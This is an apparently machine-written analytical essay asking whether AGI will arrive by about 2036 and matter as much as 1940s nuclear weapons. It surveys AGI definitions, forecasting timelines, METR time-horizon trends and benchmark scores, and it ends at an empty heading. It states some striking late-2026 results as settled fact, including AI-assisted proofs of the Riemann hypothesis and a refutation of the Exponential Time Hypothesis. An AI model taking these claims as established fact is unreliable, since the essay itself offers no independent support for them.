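# Is AI Development Heading for Artificial General Intelligence Within a Decade, and Would It Matter as Much as the Nuclear Breakthroughs of the 1940s?

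## The claim and the evidence it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, roughly the work someone can do at a desk. It is still a goal, and people disagree about exactly what would count. Many AI developers, officials and investors expect AGI within about ten years, and many of them think its arrival would matter as much as nuclear fission and the atomic bomb. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the future of war, Zweibelson (2026) writes that AI that exceeds human cognition should arrive in the next decade or less, and that as a weapon it would go beyond nuclear precedents. Some forecasts are shorter. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, thought AGI could be four years away or less, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) notes that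 analysts have likened AI to more than fifty things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, and judges that the comparison to nuclear weapons has prevailed.

The claim bundles together three premises, and it holds only if all of them do:

1. Recognition: AGI is definite enough that people could tell whether it had arrived.
2. Timing: present development reaches it by about 2036.
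3. Size: its effects would be as large as those of the nuclear breakthroughs of the 1940s.

Recognition matters because without it nobody could settle the other two. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that an explosion left no doubt about whether the Manhattan Project had reached its goal. AI has no equivalent event. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said in March 2026 that "we've achieved AGI" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*), and two months later Hassabis was still putting it years away. They presumably meant different things. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists definitions as different as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, earning $100 billion in profits, and raising world economic growth to 10%.

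The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that AGI is a well-defined concept. In a talk at DeepMind, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, Cowen (2026) accepted that very powerful AI is possible but described a continuum with no discrete point on it. The premise can still hold if people pick a threshold and keep to it, as doctors do when they agree on what body temperature counts as a fever. The greater danger is that someone changes the threshold partway through the argument, using a loose definition to show that AGI is close and a strict one to show that it is momentous. Defining AGI by its economic effects causes a related problem. If AGI means 10% world growth, then huge effects follow almost by definition, and the only hard question left is when it will arrive.

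As evidence of when AGI might arrive, people cite trends in measured performance, forecasters' judgements, and investment. Investments may show what investors really expect, because an investor who is wrong can lose the whole stake, while an executive who wrongly predicts AGI loses little. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes labs and investors organising around AI that improves itself, including a start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, that has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue it.

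How much such a stake reveals about an investor's beliefs depends on the payoff. Suppose a fund invests $1 billion and expects $20 billion back if AGI arrives by 2036, and nothing otherwise. Leaving interest aside, the bet breaks even at a 5% chance, so the fund could make it while thinking AGI unlikely. Other investors may expect good returns from AI that falls well short of AGI. AI Snake Oil suggests that AI companies' valuations may rest partly on promises of AGI, which gives their leaders a reason to keep promising it. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, sees private finance as the main difference between AI development and the Manhattan Project, which the American government paid for. He cites a colleague's remark that winding down the wartime project would not have crashed the stock market. If he is right, investment helps drive AI development, as well as being a sign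 of what investors believe.

The size premise also fails to distinguish how large an effect is from how suddenly it comes. Nuclear weapons contributed to a quick end to the Second World War and then reordered world politics for decades. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predict that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. But the Industrial Revolution was slow. Annual growth averaged below 3%, as AI Snake Oil notes, and was remarkable because it continued for decades. A technology could eventually match the Industrial Revolution's impact without having an effect like that of nuclear weapons in its first few years.

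### How frontier AI works and who builds it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It uses a neural network, a vast set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers first pretrain the network on an enormous body of data. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. In post-training, developers then refine the model for particular kinds of work, for instance by having people or automated checks grade its answers and adjusting the weights to make good answers more likely. Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international scientific review of AI.

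All of this takes compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic. Kokotajlo and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, at 3 × 10²³ operations and GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵, about 67 times as many. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ by 2025, more than 300 times GPT-3's total. It also credits better algorithms and data for AI's progress. But compute is the ingredient that money buys most directly, so spending on chips and data centres figures heavily in arguments about when AGI will come.

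An agent is a model that can act as well as answer. Software around the model lets it search the web, run programs and open files. The model chooses a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model finishes the task or gives up. The software can change what a system can do even when the model stays the same. Language models on their own have been mediocre at chess, but AI Snake Oil observes that an agent asked to play could download a chess engine and run it. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of an annual industry report, describes a test of 100 software-repair problems in which the model GLM-5.1 solved 52.5% in one setup and 65.5% in another. The model's weights were identical in both, and only the tools, background information and feedback differed. A claim about what AI can do may therefore refer to a model alone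 or to a model together with the software around it, and AGI could in principle be either.

Three American companies lead the field: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose main AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Chinese developers follow closely. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecasting post from the group behind *AI 2027*, puts the gap at about four months on a combined index of benchmarks, but says the index may understate it.

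*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes agents doing valuable work in software and science by late 2026. Models were also reaching top scores within months on tests designed to last for years. Axios reported in August that people still chose the research goals and checked the results. Performance was uneven too, and early in the year the international review recorded failures at tasks as simple as counting objects.

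### How to read a timeline

A timeline, in this field, is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. The most useful kind gives a probability for each date, because a single year leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. Take an invented forecaster who, in December 2026, spreads her expectations like this:

| Period | Chance of arrival | Total by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 3% |
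| 2028 | 5% | 8% |
| 2029 | 6% | 14% |
| 2030 | 7% | 21% |
| 2031 | 6% | 27% |
| 2032 | 5% | 32% |
| 2033 | 4% | 36% |
| 2034 | 3% | 39% |
| 2035 | 3% | 42% |
| 2036 | 2% | 44% |
| 2037–2039 | 2% a year | 50% |
| 2040–2069 | 1% a year | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% in all | 100% |

Her most likely single year for AGI to arrive is 2030. She gives it only a 7% chance, but that is higher than for any other year. Her median date, by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not, is the end of 2039, and she puts the chance of arrival within ten years at 44%. A newspaper could report these same beliefs as "expert expects AGI in 2030", "expert expects AGI in 2039" or "expert thinks AGI probably won't come within a decade". The most likely year comes well before the median because her probability peaks early and then declines over a very long period. She has no average date, since she thinks AGI may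 never arrive.

News reports have confused forecasters' most likely year with their median. *AI 2027* was named after the year its writers thought most likely, but their medians were later. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, when the group published a new model, the Guardian, the Independent and other papers compared the old most likely year with the new model's median-based results. That made the change of mind look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved to December 2030, and Lifland's to January 2035. A forecaster can also take the possibility of AGI within the next decade quite seriously and still expect it to take much longer. The same post records that in July 2022 Lifland gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2036 and had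 a median of about 2050.

Many forecasts also come with conditions, and the numbers change meaning without them. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The experts then said when they expected this if it happened at all, and their median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Dropping the "if" means multiplying by 80%, which turns that 25% into about 20% and pushes the median from 2050 to somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is rough, since it combines the middle answers to two separate questions.)

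The forecasts in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. But Anthropic has already delayed pretraining its next frontier model by six weeks, to January 2027, according to *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026). It has also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve their successors. A six-week delay barely affects a ten-year forecast, but a long series of such pauses would make progress slower than the forecasts assume.

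### How the premises can fail separately

AGI could come soon and change things slowly. In an interview reported by Heath in late 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think and "will matter much less". He expected the world to go on mostly as before, with a long gap between AGI and superintelligence, meaning far more capable AI. By July 2026 he was saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which machines speed up their own development, so his remarks are poor evidence of whether the effects will be large or small. A better argument for slow effects is that diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, takes time. Companies have to build products, train staff and reorganise work around a new technology, and lawmakers have to decide what to allow. AI Snake Oil argues that this took decades for electricity,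 computing and the internet and will take decades for AI, however capable the models become. If so, AGI could arrive within a decade without mattering as much as the nuclear breakthroughs did, at least over the period that most people making the claim care about.

Someone whose median date for AGI is 2060 can also accept everything *AI 2027* predicts about the size of the impact and disagree only about the timing. A late arrival would make the ten-year claim false without making AGI any less important.

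The full claim is less likely than the arrival of AGI alone, because it also requires AGI to matter as much as the nuclear breakthroughs did. The invented forecaster gives AGI a 44% chance of arriving by 2036. If she also thinks that an AGI arriving by then would have a 50% chance of mattering that much, she should give the full claim 22%. The 50% has to be her estimate for an early AGI in particular, because the two premises are connected. If AGI came early because AI had taken over the research that produces better AI, large effects might well follow faster than they would after a slow approach.

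AI might also have large effects without AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, using a ten-level scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 (comparable to electricity), 24% to level 9 (agriculture) and 11% to level 10 (the rise of humans). Together, these give a 70% chance of an impact at least as large as electricity's by 2040, but the panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The gap is partly due to the survey's demanding definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks involved, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could fall short of this in a few occupations and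 still transform most of the others.

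## What counts as artificial general intelligence

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is among the strictest in use. Looser ones go back to 1997, when Mark Gubrud, in a paper touching on military technology, used "artificial general intelligence" for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could do almost any industrial or military job that needs human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shane Legg came up with the same phrase in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The writer Jasmine Sun has since collected more than twenty definitions of AGI and related ideas. In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor sort them into three families, which define AGI by its effects on the world, its inner workings or its performance on tests. They think every family has a fatal flaw.

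### Effects, inner workings and tests

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such systems would matter a great deal, but they object that this definition describes the state of the world rather than a property of a machine. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, which they shouldn't. Laboratory tests can't settle the question, because their simulations leave out too much of what makes real jobs messy. People would find out only after AI had spread through the economy.

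Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, avoid part of this problem by judging a system on what it could do, whether or not anyone lets it. By this standard, an AI that could replace most workers would be AGI even if the law kept it out of their jobs. Finding out what a system could do still requires tests that resemble real work. In one attempt from 2026, Agents' Last Exam, agents carry out long professional tasks on virtual computers, typing commands and clicking through programs as people do. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, 24%, according to VentureBeat's *Surprise upset*, and developers have released stronger models since.

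Some definitions of AGI are based on a system's inner workings, and require it to understand causes, reason, plan and pick up skills as people do. Nobody can observe these workings directly, so researchers test behaviour instead. The best-known test is the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developers keep building systems that pass such tests without the humanlike workings that people hoped to detect. Morris and colleagues drop the requirement for humanlike workings, and count a system as AGI even if it isn't conscious and thinks nothing like a person.

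Some of what people mean by understanding does show up in behaviour, though, including whether a system retains what it learns. Given enough documentation, a model like OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, might work out how to use an unfamiliar software library. But its weights stay the same, so the next user has to give it the same help again, whereas an employee would be expected to remember. An examiner can test for retention by setting a task, waiting a week and setting it again. Morris and colleagues keep the ability to learn new skills as a condition of AGI.

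Most definitions rely on test scores. Developers can train a system for the test, so it may score well without being much use otherwise. Careful testing reduces this problem. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend keeping the questions private, bringing in outside auditors and varying the format. They would also give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. But they acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how much each ability matters in real work. A well-run private test could therefore show that a model has the full range of human abilities without showing how useful it would be.

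### Four definitions in detail

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI". He means a system that could prove unsolved mathematical theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult codebases from scratch. It would also act on the internet, give people directions, order materials and direct experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this definition combines capabilities of the system, such as proving theorems, with powers that people grant or withhold, such as ordering materials.

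Morris and colleagues propose levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most of those tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The percentiles cover only people who have the relevant skill, such as literate, fluent English speakers when the task is writing English. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging. They think "Competent" fits most earlier definitions of AGI but place OpenAI's at "Exceptional", so two people using reasonable definitions of AGI could mean systems of very different ability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have criticised the scheme for grading performance finely while treating a system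 as either narrow or general. They prefer five levels of generality, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, try to turn the matter into a percentage. For them, a system counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and 100 means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57:

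| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice, and other weights would give different totals. They also stress that the score measures human-level ability and doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate.

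Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, has two long-running questions about AGI, each listing tests that a single system must pass. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, set the easier target. The system must pass a fairly undemanding Turing test and the Winograd Schema Challenge, which involves working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to. It must also master a classic Atari game and do well on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted every test except the Atari game as passed, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited the results to three separate models, and a modern developer would struggle to show that its training data held so few SAT papers.

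The harder question is about a "general" AI. Manifold, another forecasting site, has a copy titled *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, which gives part of the wording. A "single unified software system" must pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it. Longterm Wiki lists the other conditions as robotic capabilities and high scores on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and APPS, a set of programming problems. The robotics condition makes this target stricter than most definitions of AGI, which leave out physical work, so a system that could automate every desk job could still fail to meet it.

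Whether the leading models of December 2026 count as artificial general intelligence depends on the definition. "Partly met" means that models satisfy some of a definition's conditions but either fail the others or have not yet been shown to satisfy them.

| Definition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not met | People still do most paid work, and do much of it better than AI could |
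| Humanlike inner workings | Cannot be tested | Researchers have no accepted way to observe understanding |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Partly met | Models prove open conjectures and write large programs, but people still choose research goals and check results |
| "Competent" level, Morris and colleagues | Partly met | Models beat the median skilled adult at many desk tasks, but no standard test covers the whole range |
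| AGI score of 100, Hendrycks and colleagues | Partly met | GPT-5 had full marks for two abilities and none for one; the project's page still listed no later model in August 2026 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Partly met | Separate models seem to have passed most of the tests, but one system must pass them all |
| Metaculus, "general" | Partly met | Exam questions and programming are within reach; no system has shown the robotic skills as well |

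### Uneven ability

Many of these verdicts are partial because AI is far better at some things than at others, a pattern researchers often call "jagged". Human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can do calculus can almost always count the people in a photograph, so an employer can infer something from an exam about skills it didn't test. That inference is much weaker for AI. GPT-5, for example, got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories.

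Even within reasoning, a model's performance can depend on how it receives the problem. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, describe results on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test in which people complete visual patterns. The best models scored lower than most people when given the puzzles as pictures. When given the same puzzles as text, they scored 15 to 40 points higher, above most people. The models could apparently reason well enough but had trouble interpreting the pictures.

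Adding up the scores hides such gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 overall with a zero for storing memories, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. Multiplying the ten scores would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero. Which method is better depends on whether a system's strengths can make up for its weaknesses, and often they partly can. A model that can't store new memories can keep a long record of its work in its input, and one that misremembers facts can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience.

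That complaint is fair if the question is whether a machine has the mental abilities of a person. An employer would care less, as long as the work got done. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its tools, but admit that this makes some results hard to interpret. For example, if a model can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory.

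Gaps can also close quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that players must work out without instructions, and people can solve all of them. In spring 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. A list of things AI can't do is therefore poor evidence about 2036 unless it comes with a reason to expect the gaps to last. Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary engineering will close most of the gaps in GPT-5's profile. The exception is learning continually from experience, which they expect to need a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024.

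### Whether AGI is a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone at all, because nobody could tell when developers had reached it and nothing in particular would follow if they had. When OpenAI released o3, Tyler Cowen said he had seen AGI, Mollick called the model a "jagged AGI", and others saw only a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that these people had different kinds of work in mind. The work needed to turn a clever model into a reliable product varies enormously between fields, so AI may take over most tasks in one industry many years before it does so in another. On this view, a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to change their plans. The company might well make the announcement anyway, since being seen as the leader helps it win customers and recruits.

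The boundary of AGI can be blurred and still separate very different systems. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes an argument of this kind, using a theoretical measure of intelligence defined as an agent's average performance across every task that a computer could in principle carry out. The measure is continuous, so any exact threshold for AGI would be arbitrary, but the argument depends only on a large difference between the systems being compared. An economy in which AI could do a tenth of all desk work would be very different from one in which it could do nearly all of it, even if historians never agreed on the year of the change.

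This reply seems right, and it shows that a vague threshold can still matter. But the claim about AGI has a deadline, so the length of the transition matters too. If AI meets all the sensible definitions within a three-year period, "AGI by 2036" will be clearly true or false unless 2036 falls within that period. If meeting them all takes twenty-five years, the claim could be true under one definition and false under another for most of a generation. The reply also doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption.

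More specific thresholds avoid some of this trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. They think this self-improvement could come well before or well after AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from AI that could engineer a pandemic virus, and from AI that could acquire resources and keep itself running indefinitely. Governments could prepare for any of these capabilities without first agreeing on what general intelligence is.

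### How the definition moves the date

Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027", but doesn't define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), finds this odd because the report, unusually, grades its own predictions each year. Of last year's ten, it counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Without a definition, whoever grades this prediction next year will have to choose one after the event.

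Forecasts that do state their terms are spread over more than twenty years:

| What has to happen | Forecast | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes the "weakly general" tests | Median September 2027 | Metaculus, second half of 2026 |
| A public model has an AGI score above 95 | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 | Khoja, in Khoja and Hiscott, October 2025 |
| One system passes the "general" tests, including robotics | Median November 2030 | Metaculus, second half of 2026 |
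| AI does almost all cognitive tasks better than people | Above 50% by 2035 | 80,000 Hours, 2026 |
| AI outperforms top-10% professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at a limited cost | Median 2050, if it happens this century | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 |

Someone who thinks AGI is more likely than not by 2036 agrees with the first four rows and disagrees with the last. Different people made these forecasts, so the definitions can't explain the whole spread. Khoja helped write the definition he used in his forecast, and he may be more optimistic than the Institute's experts.

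The two Metaculus questions are fairer to compare because similar groups of forecasters answer them at the same time. The forecast date for the question with stricter tests is now a little over three years later than for the easier one. In October 2025 the gap was more than five and a half years, with medians of October 2027 and June 2033. The date for the harder question then became much earlier while the date for the easier one hardly changed, perhaps because the easier question requires an AI to master an old video game that developers had little reason to work on.

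Defining AGI by what it does in the economy, rather than by what it could do, makes the forecast date later still, even when the forecaster's view of the technology stays the same. One forecaster, whose predictions readers debated on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave a 25% chance that by 2027 AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His central scenario allowed up to ten more years before AI was actually doing half of those jobs.

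## Whether measured progress points to AGI

Many people who expect AGI soon base their forecast on AI's performance on broad sets of tests, which has risen steadily for years. They expect the rise to continue and to bring AI level with people across most cognitive work by about 2036. Whether it continues depends mainly on growth in compute and on how much AI research AI itself takes over. It is harder to assess whether a continued rise would lead to AGI, because tests cover only part of what people do at work and nobody knows what score would amount to AGI.

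Test scores are also hard to extrapolate. As Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. Going from 40% to 50% on a test might take a small improvement in a model and going from 80% to 90% a huge one, or the reverse. A chart that curves steeply upwards may therefore reflect the choice of questions as much as the pace of progress.

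METR's time horizon partly avoids this problem by using hours of human work as its unit. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", and people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers.

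### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method that it used until autumn 2026:

1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and software can check the result.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
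3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented agent with a horizon of 8 hours and k = 1. It has an 89% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on an eight-hour task and 11% on a 64-hour task. Its 80% time horizon, which METR also reports, would be two hours.

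The time horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to be how long an AI can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Work that people could easily split up does not count as one long task, so METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### The trend so far

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than tripled each year. Growth then sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By early 2026 the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons: Now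 10x/Year*, which predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

The slowdown had not come by November 2026, when METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon still grows about tenfold a year.

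This was faster than some well-informed people expected. In January 2026, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By March the estimate for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. A working week is about 40 hours, so progress has ended up near the top of the range she thought likely.

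The recent figures are much less precise than the early ones. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough for the model to fail. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it was then using. Its November update added longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates, since few people will spend weeks on a timed task.

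*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by a blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler, suggests that errors in the human task times affect the horizons more than the doubling time. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could make the doubling time wrong too.

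Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined whether tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This accounts for some of the growth in horizons while models were passing through the two-to-30-minute range. The best models are now far beyond that range, so it can't explain why growth has stayed fast.

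### Extending the trend to a month and beyond

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. If the trend continues, the time until AI can do a one-month task is

months = doubling time × log2(167 hours / current horizon)

Growing from the current horizon of 40 hours to 167 hours is an increase of about 4.2 times, or about 2.1 doublings (log2(4.2)). The table shows the same calculation for longer tasks, counting from November 2026 and using both the latest doubling time and the slower one from the 2025 paper.

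| Length of task | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 7 months: mid-2027 | 14 months: early 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 20 months: mid-2028 | 40 months: early 2030 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 32 months: mid-2029 | 63 months: early 2032 |

Errors in measuring the current horizon make little difference. If the true figure were 2.3 times smaller, the horizon would have to double 1.2 more times, which would add four months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one. The doubling time matters far more, and it could still rise or fall. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are already advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

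The lower rows of the table are less reliable than the first. Nobody has timed a person on a self-contained ten-year task, and it isn't clear that many exist, since people usually split up work on that scale. Even the first row applies only to tasks like METR's, and METR says that horizons in other fields differ greatly, perhaps by factors of hundreds or thousands across all economically valuable work. By this calculation, AI will probably do month-long programming projects well before 2036 if anything like the recent trend continues. AGI would also require similar progress in the rest of cognitive work.

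### What late-2026 systems do

Some of that work has already followed, particularly in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central conjectures in the field in every dimension. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

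In the same month as the wave proof, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many results about which problems are hard. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the puzzle of deciding whether any combination of true and false values meets a list of conditions, each involving three variables. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Cleverer methods try fewer, but under the hypothesis the time needed must still grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed number c above zero. OpenAI's system found a method whose running time grows more slowly than that. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found its core with no human input.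 Neither refutation settles P versus NP, the field's best-known open question.

Physics has produced a similar result on more ordinary work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong until checks showed that the errors were in the human solutions.

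These results make it very hard to argue that models only repeat what they have read. However, someone had stated each problem precisely before the model started work.

The ARC-AGI tests try to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker has to infer the rule of each coloured-grid puzzle from a few examples. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, uses games instead. The early scores below come from *ARC-AGI-2* by Chollet and colleagues (2025) and *ARC-AGI-3* by the ARC Prize Foundation (2026). The later ones come from two November 2026 posts by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

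| Test | Earlier score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (all frontier models, March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2), 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | None | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

Only the standard setup allows a fair comparison with March's results or between companies. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's lower score would have been surprising in spring, and it came within eight months of the test's release.

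### Whether tidy tests predict messy work

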